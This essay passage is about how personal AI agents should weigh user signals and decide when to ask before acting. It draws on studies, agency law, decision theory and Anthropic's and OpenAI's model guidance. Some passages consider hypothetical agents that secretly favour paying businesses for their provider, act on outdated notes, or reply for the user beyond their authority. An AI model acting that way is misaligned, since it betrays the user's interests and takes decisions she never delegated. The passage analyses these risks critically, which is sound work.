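In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Foong and colleagues let people try out an AI proxy for end-of-life care. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 told an agent built on GPT-4o what they valued in daily life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose whether they would want CPR. They saw the agent's recommendation only after choosing. They then told the agent whether they agreed, and it used their feedback in the next round.

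The participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (87%), but only 56 (75%) matched what they had just chosen. In the other 19 cases the agent recommended the opposite, and participants accepted nine of those recommendations. They may have reconsidered for good reasons, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them. Either way, the 87% acceptance rate overstates how well the agent predicted their choices.

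Some people who agreed with the agent still didn't want it to decide. One man accepted four of its five recommendations but said "the bot cannot make" the decision about life support. A woman who trusted the agent still wanted a human witness, and others wanted a doctor or their family to have the final say. Some would have given the agent more control. One woman preferred it to relatives who might want her to live no matter what. A man recalled that in his mother's last hours he had panicked and told the doctor the opposite of what she wanted.

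The workshops also show why reasons matter. One widow chose CPR in most of the scenarios, although she thought it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know they had tried. If her children later said they would feel no guilt, she might well choose differently, but an agent that had stored only "wants CPR" would have no basis for reconsidering.

This was a small study with a model that is now old, and the answers had no real consequences. In a real hospital, people might hand over more or less than the participants did.

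### Authority and loyalty

Dana is more like a client who has hired someone to sell her house than like a patient in a coma. In agency law, which governs that relationship, the client is called the principal. The American Law Institute summarised the American rules in 2006 in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act. The principal can also communicate through conduct. For example, if a shop owner has watched his assistant give discounts to regular customers for a year and has never objected, she can reasonably believe that she may give the next one.

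By this test, guessing correctly is not enough. Jack Luo did want love, but a reasonable assistant would hardly have taken "join other platforms" as permission to advertise him on a dating site. Dana's silence towards her brother gave her agent no indication of how to answer him. Her remark about her family was more informative, but a human assistant who had heard it would probably not feel free to accept a dinner invitation for her. The assistant would tell her about it, and agency law generally requires agents to pass on information they know the principal would want.

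An agent who exceeds their instructions can still bind the principal. Suppose Dana publicly puts an agent in charge of selling her bicycle and privately tells the agent to take no less than $150. If the agent agrees to $120, the buyer may be able to hold Dana to that price, because he had good reason to think the agent was allowed to make the deal.

Agents also owe their principal a duty of loyalty. They must act for the principal's benefit and may not take payment from the other side unless the principal knows the relevant facts and consents. This duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Only a person or company can owe Dana loyalty. Whether the company behind her agent owes her this duty depends on its contract with her and on other law.

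### When the provider has something to sell

A travel agent would be disloyal if she secretly took money from a hotel for every guest she sent there. The company behind an AI agent may likewise earn money from advertising, a share of sales, or the time people spend using its products. Those interests can affect a user's decisions even if the agent tells her nothing false.

Suppose an agent scores restaurants out of 100 for how well they suit its user. One gets 81 and another gets 80, but the agent adds 2 points to any restaurant that pays the agent's provider. If only the second one pays, it wins by 82 to 81. The user will probably enjoy her meal and has no reason to be suspicious. Over a year, though, the agent will pick the restaurants that pay in most cases where the scores are close.

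Close calls may be common, because people often haven't decided how much one thing matters to them compared with another, as in Thoma's example of the three flats. The agent can then follow the provider's preference without overriding any of the user's, so even a perfect record of what she wants wouldn't show that it had done so.

It is hard to predict which way such a conflict would push Dana. A company that owns the messaging app gains if she and her brother start writing to each other every day, while one that profits from her conversations with the agent may gain if she stays lonely. One workshop participant said that his trust would depend on "who owns the bot". Under English law, the advocates who represent some people lacking capacity should likewise be independent, as far as practicable, of whoever will make the decision.

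The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold intimate data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by targeted advertising would have to be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, whose interests conflict. Charging users a subscription would remove some of that conflict, but the company would still profit from making its agent hard to leave.

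### Memory that the user holds

One way to make leaving easier is to let users keep the memory themselves. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes such a plan, drawn from a workshop that Stanford HAI organised with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business. Each person would have one store of memories that she could read and edit. An assistant that queried the store would receive only the entries relevant to its task, and a log would show which assistant had read or changed each entry. The design keeps what the user declared strictly separate from what a model inferred, so Dana could see that "avoids her brother" was a guess and correct it.

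In *Personal Intelligence*, Montes (2026) also proposes recording the evidence for each preference and how long it is likely to stay valid. Evidence that took effort would count for more. For example, returning a jacket reveals more about a shopper's taste than clicking on it. Montes wants to shield this record from the commercial aims of the companies that use it, since whoever controls an agent's memory and its purchases can shape what the user thinks she wants.

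Neither plan is easy to put into practice. Stanford HAI acknowledges that earlier personal data stores struggled partly because people had to host them, and that the companies best placed to build rich memories gain most from locking them in. Holding their own memory also doesn't give users control over the model that reads it, so the restaurant's 2-point bonus would still work. But the bonus would be easier to detect, because a user could give the same memory and request to two companies' agents and look more closely wherever their answers differed.

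### Dana can be asked

Most of the medical rules exist because nobody can ask the patient, but Dana is only in a meeting until six and can read a message tonight. England's Act treats deciding for someone as a last resort. People must assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and must try all practicable ways of helping her decide before concluding that she can't. An unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. Even when she lacks it, the decision-maker must consider whether she is likely to regain it, in case the decision can wait. Someone with power of attorney over her welfare may use it only when she can't decide for herself, or when they reasonably believe that she can't. If Dana's agent relied on substituted judgement to answer her brother, it would be applying a rule meant for unconscious patients when it could wait and ask her.

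The medical comparison also fits small decisions poorly. A patient's proxy makes a few grave decisions, while Dana's agent may face dozens of trivial ones a day, and she uses it partly so that she doesn't have to hear about them. Agency law suits these better because it lets agents act within the authority they have been given without checking every step. Dana is able to decide for herself, but her attention is limited, so her agent has to choose which decisions to bring to her.

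## How should an agent weigh conflicting signals, and when should it ask?

To decide which messages to bring to Dana, her agent has to combine what she has done, what she has said, and what it predicts she would want on reflection. It could rank these signals in a fixed order, treat each one as evidence and add them up, or use different methods depending on the stakes.

### Instructions first

An agent with a fixed order of priority follows an instruction if it has one. Otherwise it follows the closest stated preference, and it turns to its record of the user's behaviour only when the user has said nothing relevant. Medical proxies do something similar when they put an advance directive ahead of their own predictions. A user can predict what such an agent will do and change it with a sentence. The order also makes it harder for the agent's maker to pass off its own wishes as the user's deeper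 ones.

But a fixed order ranks even the weakest signal in a higher category above the strongest signal in a lower one. Suppose a user told her agent five years ago to book the cheapest seat, and has since paid extra for legroom on thirty flights in a row. An agent that always ranks instructions above behavior would still book the cheapest seat.

The agent also has to recognise which statements are instructions. "Decline anything on a Tuesday" clearly is one, but "I want to be closer to my family" could be an instruction, a hope or small talk. If Dana's agent treats it as an instruction, that one sentence outweighs two years of silence and the agent accepts the invitation, whereas only the silence counts if the agent treats it as small talk. The agent therefore still has to weigh evidence when it chooses a label, which a fixed order was meant to avoid.

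### Adding up the evidence

An agent can instead start from how people in general behave and adjust for each thing it knows about its user. Suppose two out of three people whose brother asks them to dinner would want to go, which is odds of 2 to 1. Suppose also that two years of silence is six times as likely from a sister who doesn't want to go as from one who does, and that a remark like Dana's is twice as likely from one who does. All three figures are invented. The odds that Dana would want to accept are then

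2 × 1/6 × 2 = 2/3

which is a chance of 0.4.

This method gives strong evidence more weight than weak evidence, whatever its source. If the agent noticed that Dana leaves most long personal messages unanswered, no matter who sends them, her silence would be weaker evidence about her brother. Changing the factor from 1/6 to 1/3 raises the chance to 0.57.

Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent once we know what Dana wants. An agent that counted fifty unanswered messages separately, each with a mild factor of 0.9, would put the chance at about 2%. But if she missed one message and was too embarrassed to answer the rest, the fifty silences share one cause and should count roughly once. An agent makes the same mistake if it counts both her silence and a note it wrote about her silence.

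Someone also has to decide whether the agent should estimate what Dana will do next or what she would want on reflection. Users don't normally choose how much weight each signal gets, either. Ellis and Huang found that two companies' models followed written prompts over past choices at different rates.

The worst fault of this method is that it treats an instruction as evidence. If Dana says "Don't accept anything from my brother", an agent that only weighs evidence will take this as a strong sign that she doesn't want to go to his dinner, and enough contrary evidence could outweigh it. But Dana was making a decision, and an assistant should not accept the invitation even if they think she would enjoy the dinner.

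### Letting the stakes decide

Many people let a human assistant reorder printer paper without asking but expect him to check before turning down a job offer. An agent could likewise act on its record of the user when the stakes are low and ask when they are high.

An agent that asks only about large matters has to recognise them first, and the invitation from Dana's brother looks small. In her calendar it takes up two hours, costs nothing and clashes with nothing. It is important only because of the history, and an agent that hasn't retrieved that history will treat the invitation like any other. Small matters can also add up. Declining one party hardly affects a user's social life, but declining thirty might, and an agent that judges each invitation separately will never ask about them.

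### The invitation in numbers

An agent can use decision theory to combine the stakes with the evidence. For each option, it multiplies the chance of being wrong by the loss if it is wrong, and it picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the chance that Dana would want to accept is 0.4, the loss from a wrong refusal is 10, and the loss from a wrong acceptance is 4. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and accepting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the agent accepts.

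| Option | Loss if she would want to go | Loss if she wouldn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Accept | 0 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Ask, when asking costs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, when asking costs 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask. If the penalty is 3, it should accept, even though Dana is more likely to decline, because a wrong refusal is two and a half times as bad as a wrong acceptance. Accepting is therefore better than refusing whenever the probability that she wants to go is above 4/14, or about 0.29. A question helps most at exactly that probability, where it reduces the expected penalty by about 2.9. This is less than 3, so with a penalty of 3 the agent would never ask, however unsure it was.

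The 0.4 comes from the evidence, but somebody has to choose the 10 and the 4 by judging how much worse a lost chance of reconciliation is than an awkward cancellation. If we swap those two losses, refusing has an expected loss of 1.6 and accepting 6, although nothing about Dana has changed. A designer who thinks families ought to make up could therefore make the agent accept just by raising the loss assigned to refusal.

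The expected losses also depend on which losses the agent counts, and whose. The table leaves out her brother's disappointment, and it assigns no loss to a correct reply, even though Dana may have wanted to write it herself. Suppose she dislikes having software answer her brother, and this adds 2 units of loss to any reply the agent sends, even a correct one. Accepting then has an expected loss of 4.4 and refusing 6, so the agent should ask even if asking has a loss of 3. However the losses are counted, the calculation doesn't give the agent authority to answer for her, because it only ranks the replies by expected harm.

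A mistake does less harm when Dana can easily undo it. If her agent reserves a restaurant table with free cancellation, a wrong booking might mean a loss of 0.5. With a 60% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.3, so it isn't worth asking her if the interruption is a loss of 1. A message to her brother is harder to undo, but the agent can often choose a less disruptive time to ask. Asking Dana in the middle of a meeting might mean a loss of 3, compared with 1 after dinner. If her brother doesn't need an answer until Friday, the agent can wait.

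### When asking goes wrong

Interruptions add up, so an agent can sometimes do better by batching its questions. Suppose thirty messages a day each carry an expected loss of 0.5 if the agent handles them without asking, and each separate question interrupts Dana enough to count as a loss of 1. None of the messages is worth asking about individually. But if Dana can review all thirty in one evening digest for a total loss of 3, she avoids an expected loss of 15. This works only if she reads the digest properly, and she may skim a list of thirty items.

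The table assumed that Dana's answer would be right. Suppose instead that the agent shows her a drafted acceptance with an "approve" button. She always taps it when she wants to go, but out of habit she also taps it 70% of the time when she doesn't. Asking now has an expected loss of

1 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 4 = 2.68

which is worse than accepting without asking. With these figures, the question stops being worthwhile once she waves through more than about 58% of the acceptances she doesn't want. The agent can make a habitual yes less likely by asking fewer questions and leaving the answer blank.

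A question can also steer the answer even if everything in it is true. Dana might say yes both to "You said you want to be closer to your family. Shall I accept your brother's invitation?" and to "You haven't replied to your brother in two years. Shall I decline?" The agent should mention both facts or neither, and let her accept, decline or decide later. Without the last option, she might answer hastily just to dismiss the question.

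### Deciding in advance how to decide

A user can avoid many of these questions by deciding beforehand how to handle a class of them. Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices second-order decisions in a 1999 article of that name, which compared strategies by how much thought each takes in advance and how much it leaves for later.

A standing rule takes a lot of thought at the start and little afterwards. A rule such as "decline work events at weekends" suits decisions that are frequent and alike. A rule that fixes the answer works less well for invitations from Dana's family, because she can't foresee them all. But a rule can also leave the decision to her. "Show me anything from my family before you reply" takes her a few seconds to write, and it still works after a quarrel or a reconciliation. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also discussed presumptions, which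 are rules that give way when there is a good enough reason. "No calls after nine, unless it's my mother" is a presumption with the exception written in.

Delegating a decision saves a person thought because somebody else does the work. It makes sense when the delegate knows more or has more time, and when the person can trust the delegate's motives. An agent may well know more than its user about train times, but it probably knows less about her brother, so letting it make a decision about him would save her effort without improving the decision.

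People can also take small, reversible steps that each require little thought. Dana could thank her brother, ask how he is, and see how he replies before deciding whether to have dinner with him. Her agent would learn more from that exchange than from another year of old messages. But even a small step can be impossible to take back. Any reply would end two years of silence, so the agent shouldn't send even a short, friendly message on its own.

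### Questions before, corrections afterwards

An agent can also learn from being corrected. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called PAHF that combines questions with corrections. When it gets a request, it searches its memory for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the memory doesn't help, it asks the user and stores the answer. If the user objects after it acts, it adds to its memory or rewrites the old entry.

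In their example, the system asks Kate what she likes to drink, learns that it is Coke, and brings her one. The next day it brings Coke again, but she is sleepy and says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Later it brings tea, but she has switched to coffee. Asking prevented a mistake the first time, but the system didn't ask the next two times because it already had an answer from her.

Liang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of tasks. In one, a simulated household robot had to fetch the right item or put something in the right place for 40 users. In the other, an agent shopped for 20 users and had to pick one of three products or buy nothing. Many of the wrong products had several features the user loved and one she would not accept. The users were simulated, with language models answering the agents' questions in character. The agents first learned each user's tastes and took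 a test on new tasks. The researchers then changed the users' tastes, let the agents learn again, and gave them a second test. In both tests, the agents relied on memory and got no feedback. The table shows the share of test tasks they got right.

| Agent | Household, original tastes | Household, changed tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
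| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the household users' tastes changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory. Once it had written confident notes, it no longer detected any ambiguity, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated tastes. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain won't catch its confident mistakes. Dana's agent could likewise keep acting on a note that says "avoids her brother" after it stops being true, without checking with her.

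Questions added only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points to the scores of agents that already learned from corrections. But the test scores leave out mistakes the agents made while learning, and questions prevented many of those. Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on total mistakes. Each change of taste causes about one mistake before the user corrects it. In ambiguous tasks, a well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the remaining chance of error by m. Suppose a user's tastes change 5 times over 1,000 tasks, and 200 of the tasks are ambiguous. If the agent asks two three-way questions about each ambiguous task, it should make roughly 5 + 200/9, or about 27, mistakes. The proof doesn't penalize the agent for the 400 questions it would ask.

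The simulated users answered every question the agents asked and, unlike real users, never grew tired of it. Real users can also correct only the mistakes they see. If a robot brings the wrong drink, the user notices at once. If Dana's agent declines the dinner, she may not learn of it until months later, and her correction would improve the agent's next reply but wouldn't undo the one it already sent.

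### What people say they would hand over

People differ in how many questions they want from an agent, and the same person may want more for some tasks than for others. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey had 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, and each person saw one random scenario from each area. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

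Travel scored highest, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. People chose full automation in 25% of the communication scenarios, more than in any other area and well above the overall 15%. Many people might therefore let an agent answer their messages, but perhaps not a message like Dana's, which concerns a family matter. When Wheeler and colleagues asked how the AI should do the task, people wanted help or collaboration in 92% of the answers about support in emotional distress. For appointment scheduling, they wanted the AI to carry out the task itself in 77% of the answers.

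Some people wanted an AI to act on its own but leave some decisions to them. One would let it find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to act autonomously but leave major changes for review. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often favoured having the AI do much of the work while they kept the final say.

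The numbers support that conclusion only in part. Of 2,156 usable answers, 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or final authority for the person. That figure probably understates how many people want this, because the question asked how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval. Someone who asks an AI to "help" may assume that she will decide. So the survey can't show how many people would insist on the final say, and it would be a mistake to treat everyone who didn't mention it as having given it up.

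Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. But after adjusting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people would delegate no less when a task affected the well-being of people they cared about. If that holds for real messages, an agent can't count on its user's settings to protect people like Dana's brother. The tasks were hypothetical, though, and 62% of the sample viewed AI positively.

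### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

When a user hasn't set any rules, an agent falls back on how its developer trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out Anthropic's aims for Claude. OpenAI published the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

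Anthropic wants Claude to weigh several things together when following instructions, including the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and her final goals, the motives behind the request. Claude may object to how a user wants something done, but it should respect her right to decide matters within her own life. OpenAI relies more on rank, using a chain of command to determine which instruction applies when several conflict. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. This fixed order ranks people, so it doesn't settle Dana's case, where the remark and the silence both come from her.

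The companies are closer on unstated goals. OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers except in certain categories of harmful request. The new version gives more attention to what people mean and makes "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of its five values. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations and memories as evidence of a person's intentions and preferences. Anthropic also wants Claude to infer what users leave unsaid, but warns it against making "too many of its own assumptions" about what they really want.

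Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests for when an agent should check with the user. Anthropic tells Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a principle from September 2025 that an agent may act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, and should prefer reversible approaches. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the October 2026 version revised the guidance on side effects. Suppose Dana's agent is sure that she wants to go to dinner. Anthropic's advice about ambiguity gives it no reason to ask, but under OpenAI's principle it would still need her agreement before it accepted. Claude might also leave the reply to Dana, but out of respect for her right to make decisions about her own life.

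Anthropic is more explicit about long-term well-being. It wants Claude to weigh a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", which gives reflective preferences their own role. It also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and leaves Claude to balance these concerns. OpenAI puts more emphasis on human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Its value of "care" covers the circumstances of everyone affected, which would include Dana's brother. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

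Both companies encourage human relationships. Anthropic lists "encouraging genuine connection" among the signs of real care and counts fostering isolation as corrosive. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. These precautions are reasonable for a chatbot that lonely people talk to. But in an agent that answers family messages, the same values could make it treat a wrong refusal as a more serious mistake, and Dana would never see how much weight it gave that mistake.

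The documents are also an imperfect guide to what the models do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match Anthropic's ideals. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.
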